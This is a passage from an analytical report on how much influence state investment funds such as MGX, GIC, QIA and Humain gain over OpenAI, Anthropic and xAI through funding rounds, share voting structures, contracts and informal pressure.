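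The condition became more important when OpenAI put off its listing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, and in September Altman said it would be "ill-advised" to list then. Unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first, delaying the listing also delays Amazon's $35 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion.

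Investors in the UAE proposed the new round to OpenAI in September, according to *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026). At first OpenAI acted as if it had plenty of alternatives, asking for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money and presenting that price as fixed instead of negotiating it with a lead investor. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 5 October that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might together invest up to $10 billion, and that OpenAI was also talking to the asset manager BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and two existing investors.

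The fixed price lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI cut its valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. By then the UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, and OpenAI was also negotiating with the UAE for more compute.

The round then shrank as well. On 6 November, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a brief from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reported that OpenAI had cut its target by at least a third and now hoped to raise up to $20 billion in two parts. It gave the original asking price as up to $1.5 trillion. The UAE group, which included MGX, expected to be the largest investor, with a commitment of several billion dollars. SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing investments of hundreds of millions. OpenAI closed a first part of $11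 billion later that month at the $1.25 trillion valuation.

The UAE group was probably pivotal in this round. Even a $3 billion commitment would be more than a quarter of the $11 billion first part, and the next-largest investors were offering perhaps a tenth as much as the group. They now included SoftBank, which had promised $30 billion in March. The stronger evidence is that the round shrank while the UAE group was still in it. If other investors had been waiting to take the group's place, OpenAI could have used their money to reach $30 billion.

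OpenAI may also have raised less because it didn't want to sell as many shares at the lower price. The price cut cost its owners little. Raising $20 billion at $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion means giving up an extra 0.17% of the company, worth about $2 billion. OpenAI described the round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, but a company would be unlikely to tell investors that it was desperate.

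A pivotal investor in a round has less power if the lab can do without the round. The $87 billion from March would cover about two years of operating losses at $10.9 billion a quarter. This estimate is rough because operating losses differ from cash spent and OpenAI may not have received all the money at once. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. If the autumn round had failed, OpenAI would probably have kept running but built more slowly.

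In about seven months, the same fund went from being a minor investor in OpenAI to a leading member of the company's most important group of investors, though the fund's stake cannot have changed much. Any leverage Abu Dhabi gained during that time came from other investors losing interest.

### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic raised $108 billion in three rounds within nine months: $13 billion in September 2025 at a $183 billion valuation, $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion, and $65 billion in May at $965 billion. According to GIC (2026), it made a "significant investment" in the first round and led the second with Coatue. GIC also co-led the third. QIA invested in the September and May rounds.

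MGX invested in February and May, but it may have first bought a stake earlier. Varghese (2026) writes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round, whereas The Intercept reported that MGX first invested in that round.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document American companies file before listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. In the first half of the year, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

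The same filing shows a loss of about $80 billion, which came from notes Anthropic had earlier issued to borrow money. The notes could convert into shares, so when the shares rose in value, so did the amount Anthropic owed the noteholders. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company, so the loss does not show that Anthropic urgently needs money.

No state fund has disclosed the size of its stake in Anthropic, but MGX's can be estimated. A spokesperson said MGX's stake showed a gain of about $20 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, as Varghese reported from Bloomberg. If Anthropic was then worth $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range that Wheatley reported it was seeking, the gain alone would equal 1.3% of the company, so MGX must own more than that. If MGX paid the February valuation on average, its shares cost about $7 billion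 and make up about 1.8% of the company. A higher market value would lower these percentages, and buying more at the May price would raise them, but around 2% is a reasonable guess.

On that estimate, MGX supplied about 5% of the money Anthropic had raised. Without MGX, Anthropic would have had about $124 billion in October instead of $131 billion, so it is hard to call Anthropic dependent on MGX. Anthropic has raised more in total than the $100 billion Amodei mentioned in his memo as available in the Middle East, and apparently only a fairly small part came from MGX. QIA's contributions are unknown, so the full Gulf share could be larger.

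GIC in February 2026 is the best candidate for a pivotal state investor in Anthropic. Losing a lead investor late can upset a whole round, but Anthropic could very likely have replaced GIC. Coatue could have led instead, and three months later Anthropic raised more than twice as much at two and a half times the valuation. Anthropic may have been more vulnerable in September 2025, when it was raising much less and had less backing, but that round's investors did not publish what they paid.

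The case for future dependence rests on what Anthropic has promised to spend. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion. The $417 billion covers only future leases of compute and infrastructure. It presumably leaves out other contracts, such as those for cloud services, which would explain much of the gap.

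Other published totals count only certain deals, or count them at different dates. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports a figure of at least $110 billion by October. Anthropic also announced some agreements in terms of electrical power, such as five gigawatts of capacity from Google and Broadcom, so including them in a dollar total requires guessing the price.

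If the $800 billion were spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, and it had enough cash to make these payments for about 20 months without any revenue. It may therefore need more outside money, especially if growth slows, but it has time to choose where to get it.

Anthropic can now also raise money on the public market. *Anthropic IPO &amp; Cap Table* (Negi, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day. They closed that day at $97.17, up 17%. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. Order books exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order tend to ask for more. Even so, Anthropic would almost certainly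 have sold all the shares without any state funds, though one of them, MGX, did buy more.

### xAI after the merger

xAI once raised $20 billion in a round that MGX joined and to which Humain contributed $3 billion. QIA owns shares as well. Humain's 15% is more than twice the share that MGX could possibly have supplied in OpenAI's March round, so xAI has the clearest record of relying on a single state fund for a noticeable part of its money.

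Losing Humain would have left xAI with $17 billion. Whether that would have hurt xAI depends on who else wanted to buy shares, and its owner had an unusual alternative in his other companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), SpaceX was xAI's parent by June 2026. SpaceX has since gone public, and it earns money by leasing out compute, some of it to Anthropic. To raise money, xAI now has to persuade its parent, which can sell shares to the public, instead of persuading state funds to buy shares in a standalone AI lab.

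Humain may have been pivotal when xAI was raising that round, but the known figures are not enough to tell. Neither Humain nor any other state fund looks pivotal for xAI now. Some dependence could return if SpaceX's share price fell far enough to make selling more shares unattractive, but the state funds would then be negotiating with a much larger company that also has rocket and satellite businesses.

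### The three labs compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent funding | $122bn in March 2026; $11bn in November as the first part of up to $20bn | $65bn in May 2026; stock-market listing in November | $20bn before it became part of SpaceX |
| State investors | MGX and other UAE funds, Temasek | GIC, MGX, QIA, Temasek | Humain, MGX, QIA |
| What they paid | Undisclosed; at most $9bn in March, several billion in the autumn | Undisclosed | Humain $3bn; others undisclosed |
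| Their stakes | Undisclosed | MGX perhaps 2%; others undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Cash in hand | No public accounts | $131bn in October 2026 | Shared with SpaceX |
| Profit or loss | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn in the third quarter | Cash flow of +$3.9bn in the first half of 2026 | Now part of SpaceX's results |
| Other money | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Broadcom, public shareholders | SpaceX and its public shareholders |
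| Was a state fund pivotal? | Not in March; the UAE group probably was in the autumn | Probably not | Possibly Humain before the merger; not now |

Mistral, a French lab, is missing from the table of funding rounds because its best-documented tie to MGX is a data-centre venture. MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France, and Mistral will have priority in using it. A lab can rely on a state fund in this way without selling it any shares, so the table leaves out some dependence.

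### What the technology companies supply

Amazon, Google and the chipmakers are much better candidates for pivotal investors than any state fund. Anthropic's filing projected that after the listing Amazon would own 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Together that is about 14 times the estimate for MGX. (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. The two figures fit together only if the cap leaves some shares out.)

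Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, is financing Anthropic's chip rental with $42 billion of notes, more than the entire February round. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash.

These companies also supply things that are harder to replace than money. Anthropic trains Claude mainly on AWS, and 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, where business customers buy Claude along with other computing services. If an investor left, Anthropic would lose only cash, but a dispute with Amazon could threaten its cash, chips and sales together. By Pfeffer and Salancik's tests, Anthropic depends far more on Amazon than on Abu Dhabi.

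The companies' money often comes with conditions too. In April 2026, Amazon promised Anthropic a further $25 billion, up to $20 billion of which depends on milestones, and Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Like Amazon's terms for OpenAI, these are mostly the ordinary business conditions that Neher's theory predicts. The terms of the UAE group's investment in OpenAI are not public. OpenAI planned to raise that round in two parts while negotiating with the UAE over compute, so it matters a great deal whether the second part depends on a data-centre agreement.

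The size of the corporate investments supports the passive-holder claim, because it shows that labs have had other sources of funding. But a lab that worries about relying on Amazon may value a state fund that has no cloud service to sell. Some of the alternative investors also have close ties to Abu Dhabi. MGX runs a $30 billion infrastructure venture with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia, and BlackRock was the other large investor that OpenAI approached in the autumn. If MGX had left the round over a political dispute, BlackRock might have replaced it, but would have had to consider its own relationship with MGX.

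### What MGX would lose

MGX has had a good reason to keep investing whether or not labs grant its requests. If it had tried to win a concession by refusing to buy Anthropic shares, it would have missed some or all of its $20 billion gain. That gain equals about 40% of its new $49 billion fund, although MGX may hold some of its Anthropic shares outside that fund.

The fund has also told people that it wants to grow. In February it was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets under management, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). To reach that target, it needs labs to let it into their funding rounds. When investors want many more shares than a lab is selling, the lab decides who gets them. A threat to stay out of a round would therefore be much weaker against Anthropic than against OpenAI, which had trouble filling its autumn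 round.

MGX's stakes in all three labs have the opposite effect, because they cushion it against a loss at any one of them. It could also gain when a lab rents compute from a rival's owner, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. At its October meeting, MGX's board reviewed its investments in both companies and noted that SpaceX's leasing revenue was growing faster. But all three labs could suffer if investors lost enthusiasm for AI in general, and a public quarrel between a lab and one of its best-known backers could contribute to that.

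MGX's interests are also hard to separate from the state's. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading while a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. A $20 billion profit helps such a delegation by making the UAE look like an attractive investor.

### Gulf money during the Iran conflict

The 2026 conflict with Iran gave Gulf governments other urgent uses for their money, so it could have tested how labs cope when state funding is in doubt. But MGX kept investing that year. It co-led part of OpenAI's round in March, joined Anthropic's in May, discussed contributing to a UAE commitment of up to $10 billion in the autumn and bought more of Anthropic in November. QIA also invested in May.

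However, a fund can keep appearing on investor lists while investing less, and because MGX doesn't publish the amounts, even a large cut would be hard to see. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes MGX's use of outside investors for the fund it had raised by June as a first for the emirate and a step towards becoming a global asset manager. Bringing in outside investors would also have been a sensible way to keep buying AI companies with less of Abu Dhabi's own money, and the timing fits both explanations.

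OpenAI asked Abu Dhabi's funds for money in January, and by the end of March three technology companies had promised it $110 billion. Anthropic raised $15 billion from cloud companies and dozens of other investors in May, then turned to the stock market. Both labs could have managed without Gulf money that spring, though OpenAI would have missed it in October.

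## What votes and rights state funds hold

OpenAI needed Abu Dhabi's money in the autumn of 2026, but a company can need an investor's money without giving that investor any formal say. The labs' legal documents are the best evidence for the claim that state funds are passive holders, and Anthropic's are the fullest. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before listing, sets out who controls the company. It sold the shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

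### Who decides what at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common shares, which separate votes from money almost completely. Investors own Class A or Class N shares, which are worth the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each Class A share one vote and each Class N share none, except where the law requires one. The other three classes (E, F and T) carry votes but no claim on the company's value.

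At most companies, the shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive and approve the biggest decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, using the single Class T share. Investors have no vote on those directors, however many shares they own. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted four trustees and one vacancy in October. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a health charity, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to head the US central bank.

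Shareholders elect the other directors, and decide almost everything else put to them, in a general vote. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, and all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds the Class F share, so the co-founders win every ordinary vote on which most of them agree. The prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

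New shares don't dilute the Class F share, which matters when a state fund invests repeatedly. Founders usually lose some voting power each time their company sells new shares, so an investor who keeps buying can slowly gain control. But if MGX bought half of all the Class A shares, it would cast about 25% of the general vote, and the co-founders could still outvote it every time. The co-founders also keep the Class F votes when they give away their own shares, as each has pledged to do with 80% of them.

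The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. Employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters, but Mowshowitz argues that employees and founders together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is a weaker check on the founders than it first appears, but outside investors gain no power as a result.

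Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors can therefore turn down a profitable request from a shareholder more safely than an ordinary company's directors could. However, Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue the directors for failing to balance these interests. Any state fund with a large stake would qualify, but so would many other investors, and a lawsuit would be a slow and very public way to put pressure on a lab.

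### How much a 2% stake counts

The state funds probably own Class A shares, because Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists the seven buyers of new Class N shares in November, none of them a state fund: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Class A was the only class on sale to the public, so any shares MGX bought through the listing came with votes. Because Anthropic says only "primarily", a fund could have taken some Class N shares earlier.

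No state fund is known to own more than 5% of Anthropic. MGX's stake is perhaps 2%. GIC has about 1%, for which it paid more than $4.5 billion over three rounds, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. QIA's stake is harder to estimate because nobody has published the amounts it invested. Zawya reported that QIA also invested in February 2026, its third round in a row. A prospectus must name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. To own 5% of Class A, QIA would need about 3.3% of the whole company, worth around $50 billion at the listing price. A stake that large is very unlikely, because Anthropic left QIA off its list of significant backers in May.

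Suppose a state fund owns 2% of Anthropic, all in Class A. Amazon's 14.7% and Google's 13.7% are in Class N, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's own charitable fund has about another 5% in Class N. If all the other shares are Class A, that class makes up 66.6% of the company, and the state fund owns 3.0% of the class (2 divided by 66.6). Class A has 49.9% of the general vote, so the state fund casts 1.5% of the total (3.0% of 49.9%).

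The figure does not depend much on the assumptions. Chipmakers also own some Class N shares, and if Class N made up 40% of the company, the fund would cast 1.7% of the votes. If the fund owned 2% of Class A instead of 2% of the whole company, it would cast 1.0%.

The percentage also overstates the fund's power, because no bloc of Class A shares can outvote the co-founders' 50.1%. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these shares make up roughly a seventh of the class and bring the founders' total to about 57% of the general vote.

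| Decision | Share of the vote cast by a fund with 2% of Anthropic | Could the fund change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the trust's directors, who form a majority of the board | 0% | No |
| General vote when most founders agree | 1.5% | No |
| General vote when the founders are deadlocked | 3% | Only if other Class A votes are almost evenly split |
| Vote of Class A holders alone | 3% | Only if other Class A votes are almost evenly split |
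| General vote after the founders' share has ended | 3% | Only if other Class A votes are almost evenly split |

The fund's votes carry more weight in a deadlock because the Class F votes are then divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which doubles the weight of every Class A share. Class A holders would rarely vote alone. Delaware law requires them to do so if, for example, the company wants to change its charter in a way that harms Class A in particular.

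State funds probably had more formal rights in Anthropic before it went public. Private companies usually sell investors preferred shares, whose holders can often veto certain decisions as a group, such as a sale of the company. A fund with a 2% stake would still have needed many other investors to join it to use that veto. Going public normally converts preferred shares into common shares, which ends the veto. OpenAI is still private, so its investors may have a similar veto.

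### OpenAI and SpaceX

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, so a state fund that owns 2% of the corporation has no vote on who they are. If each share carries one vote on other matters, such as a merger, the fund would cast about 2% of the votes on those.

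OpenAI has no known equivalent of the founders' 50.1%, so a small shareholder could in principle tip a close vote, though only as a junior partner in a coalition. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) estimated in March that Microsoft owned about 23% of OpenAI, SoftBank 13%, Amazon 6% if it pays everything it has promised, and Nvidia 4%. None of them controls the company.

The rules on safety are stricter than the rules on voting. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring on the condition, among others, that a committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. Another condition bars the corporation's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. Under this rule, a state fund's wish for a quicker return should not affect whether OpenAI releases a model.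 But the rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because a director could argue that OpenAI can't pursue its mission if it runs out of money.

xAI's investors now own part of a much larger company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Humain had paid $3 billion for its shares when xAI was worth about $230 billion, which comes to 1.3% of xAI. The merger turned that into roughly a quarter of one percent of SpaceX, before SpaceX's listing diluted it further. Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes through shares that carry extra votes, so Humain's can't change an ordinary result. That leaves Humain with even less voting weight than MGX has in Anthropic.

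### A legal test for influence without control

Voting rules determine who wins a dispute if it goes to a vote, but investors and labs would normally try to avoid one. Competition authorities have had to consider how a minority shareholder might influence a company without a vote, because a large company could use a minority stake to reduce competition from a rival.

British merger law recognises three levels of power over a company. A controlling interest usually means holding a majority of the votes. De facto control means deciding the company's policy in practice without a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, means being able to affect that policy. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces this law, normally expects a stake above 25% to give material influence. It may examine any stake of 15% or more, and smaller ones if the investor has other ties to the company.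 In 2007 the authorities found that the broadcaster BSkyB had material influence over its rival ITV with a 17.9% stake, partly because many of ITV's other shareholders did not vote.

Under the CMA's guidance, a lender can also have material influence over a company that relies on it heavily, for example if it could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company followed a particular policy. The dependence claim is nearly the same, with the next funding round in place of the loan, so an established legal test recognises that the mechanism can exist. But the test requires a high degree of dependence, and a fund that a lab could easily replace would not meet it.

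The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI is the best example of influence without votes. Microsoft had no voting seat on OpenAI's board, but the CMA found that the company had a "high level of material influence", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA considered Microsoft's investment, its involvement in governance and its supply of computing power, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority closed investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI partnership*. It asked for comments in December 2023, soon after Microsoft had helped Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive, and announced its decision in March 2025, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

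The CMA still decided that it had no power to investigate further. Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, so the authority could act only if that influence had since grown into de facto control. Joel Bamford, an executive director at the CMA, wrote that it had not. According to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, he also warned against reading the decision as clearing the partnership of concerns. Some critics suspected that the government had pressed the authority to go easy on technology companies.

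Timing may also have helped Microsoft. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* points out that the terms of the partnership changed while the CMA was reading large numbers of the companies' internal documents. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier. OpenAI then depended on Microsoft less, which made it harder for the CMA to find de facto control.

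In September 2024 the CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales were below the legal threshold of £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any British market was too small. It did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, so the case is almost no evidence about leverage. In November 2024 the CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

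The Google decision is the strongest official support for the claim that state funds are passive holders. Siegler puts Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14% in early 2025. Google also supplied Anthropic with computing power and sold access to its models. If all of that fell short of material influence, a state fund with 2% and no cloud business almost certainly would too. However, Anthropic could turn to Amazon, its larger backer, and a lab with no such alternative might be easier to influence with the same stake.

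The test is also about a company's commercial policy, such as its prices, products and strategy. If a government asked a lab to make its chatbot say less about the country's prisons, the change would barely affect competition, so a competition authority would have little reason to look for it.

The Microsoft decision, however, shows that a party without votes can have influence, which rules out the simplest version of the passive-holder claim. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion when that was most of what OpenAI had raised, and for years it supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power. The UAE's position in OpenAI's autumn round also rested on money and compute, but in much smaller amounts.

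### Rights that come from business contracts

Investors can also get a say through contracts that don't involve shares. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, as they stood in September 2024. Staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents, so the report contains details that the companies had not made public.

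The staff found that the cloud companies had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". At least one received advance notice of important decisions at the lab, at least one saw weekly revenue figures, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but a spokesperson said it would keep receiving information from OpenAI.

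Amazon and Google had no votes at Anthropic, and Microsoft had none on OpenAI's board, yet at least one of these three partners had a contractual say in when and where a lab released its models. The lab effectively could not launch a new model on its own service before offering it through the partner's cloud, or attract customers by reserving a substantially better model for its own service. The purpose of this term was commercial and unrelated to safety.

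The FTC's staff qualified these findings by noting that some partners had used their rights more than others, and that some rights could affect a lab's daily work more than others. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

State funds don't necessarily have similar rights. The cloud companies got theirs through deals to supply computing power and sell the labs' models, and a fund that only buys shares has no such deal. Broadcom is a more recent example of an investor that also does business with a lab, since it supplies Anthropic's chips and helps to finance them. In November it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Those shares have no votes, but the chip supply and financing give Anthropic plenty of reasons to listen to Broadcom.

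A state fund can, however, form its own business ties with a lab. In May 2026 GIC (2026) announced that it was joining the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs in helping Anthropic launch a company that will install Claude in other businesses. This will give GIC regular business with Anthropic beyond its 1% stake. GIC also plans to keep its shares now that Anthropic is listed, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Singapore's rules make political use of the relationship unlikely. But a Gulf fund in the same position would have access to the lab's managers that the voting figures don't show, and a government that hosted a lab's data centres would have much more.

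### Why state funds accept passive terms

American law gives state funds a strong reason to ask for few rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can recommend that the president block or undo a foreign purchase on national security grounds. Since 2018 its powers have also covered small stakes in companies with sensitive technology or personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to technical secrets, or a part in decisions about the technology. The committee generally can't review an investment that gives the fund none of these rights and no other way to control the company. Passive terms are therefore quicker and safer for a fund whatever its motive, so the lack of a board seat is weak evidence of what the fund wants. The rules also give any fund that does want influence a reason to seek it informally, but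 this is risky because the committee can count informal arrangements when it decides whether a foreign investor has control.

### What the filings leave out

An investor can have rights that appear in no public document. A side letter is a private agreement that gives one investor something the others lack, such as regular briefings or a guaranteed place in the next round. A listed company has to publish contracts that are important to its investors, but a promise to brief one fund twice a year might not count as important. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish even the important ones. The FTC's staff learned about the cloud companies' rights only by compelling them to hand over documents, and the agency still blacked out many details before publication. No authority has published a similar study of state funds. If the foreign-investment committee has examined their deals with labs,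 its reviews are confidential.

Informal access is even harder to trace. The head of a lab would probably take a call from a fund that had invested several billion dollars. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to follow a US rule against giving important information to favoured shareholders before the public gets it, unless those shareholders agree to keep it secret and not trade on it. MGX can still ask Anthropic for anything it wants, because the rule only limits what Anthropic can tell it.

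The expectation of more money, which worried Amodei, would not appear even in a side letter, and both parties could truthfully say they had agreed to nothing. Outsiders can, however, check how much a lab still needs to raise. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the share sale to its suppliers, according to Zinner, while OpenAI still had to fill the second part of its autumn round.

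## How labs have responded to pressure from parties without votes

There is almost no public evidence of what foreign state funds ask of AI labs. Other parties without votes have pressed labs much more openly, and their demands, threats and results are on record. Some were investors, and others were branches of the American government, which owned no shares in the labs but had legal powers over them.

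### OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Microsoft and other investors, including the venture firm Thrive Capital, wanted Altman back.

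These investors could withhold a lot from OpenAI. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computing power, and much of Microsoft's investment had yet to arrive. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it could have called off the deal.

The investors pressed the board all weekend without success. On Sunday night the directors appointed a different chief executive, Emmett Shear. On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

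The timing suggests that the staff's threat to leave decided the matter. But Microsoft had made that threat much easier to carry out by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Without the offer, 700 people would have had to find new jobs individually, although rival labs would gladly have hired many of them. Many employees also stood to make large sums from Thrive's planned purchase, which gave them a personal reason to want Altman back. So the investors' money probably affected the outcome mainly by influencing the staff.

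A state fund would struggle to copy Microsoft's part. Microsoft could offer to take in a whole lab because it had the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. MGX, which did not exist until the following year, could pay for a breakaway company but could not immediately give it a working supercomputer. A fund could more easily copy Thrive's part. MGX joined a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares in October 2025, and a fund that threatened to pull out of such a deal would give the staff a reason to take its side.

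### Money that depended on a restructuring

The contracts for OpenAI's next two funding rounds included an investor's demand. At the time, OpenAI capped investors' profits, and its non-profit had the final say. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and OpenAI said in December 2024 that its unusual structure was deterring them.

The first condition came with OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that some investors could renegotiate or take their money back if OpenAI did not make specific changes within two years. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* describes the promise more broadly, as one made to the investors in the round. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was among them.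 If the broader description is right, MGX had a right to its money back unless OpenAI changed its legal form.

The second condition came with the $40 billion round of March 2025, which MGX also joined. To receive the full amount, OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year. PYMNTS reported that $20 billion, half the round, was at risk, while a CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia gave the figure as $10 billion. SoftBank was supplying most of the money, and no public document shows whether MGX's payment depended on the deadline.

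The investors in this round received convertible notes, which would turn into ordinary shares once OpenAI restructured. Until then they were lenders, so if OpenAI had missed the deadline, it would still have owed the money it had already taken, and it would have received less new money.

The sums were large for OpenAI at the time. It expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025, so $20 billion was more than a year and a half of sales. Returning the $6.6 billion from 2024 would have taken more than that year's revenue of $3.7 billion.

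OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before the deadline. It already wanted the change, because ordinary shares would help it raise far more in future. The investors' condition added a deadline and a penalty to that plan, so the episode is better evidence that conditional funding can speed up a lab's plans than that it can change them.

The investors also had to accept a different restructuring from the one OpenAI first proposed, which would have ended the non-profit's control. Musk sued to stop that plan, and former employees and leaders of other non-profits asked regulators to block it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal power over the conversion, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said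 the company "made several changes" because of its talks with the two offices (Fortune, 2025).

California's attorney general also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, without the state investing anything. A Gulf government might well want a similar promise about location. Investors with billions of dollars at stake set the timetable, but two officials with no money in the company changed the plan.

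A state fund could tie a tranche to a data centre in the same way, but only if a lab agreed to the contract. In 2024 OpenAI was popular enough with investors to make its own demands, and it asked them not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. MGX now owns stakes in both, so it either never agreed to the request or was not bound by it for long.

### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

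Anthropic's investors wanted it to settle its dispute with the US Department of Defense, but its leaders did not. Anthropic had signed a contract with the department in the summer of 2025 worth up to $200 million. The department later asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

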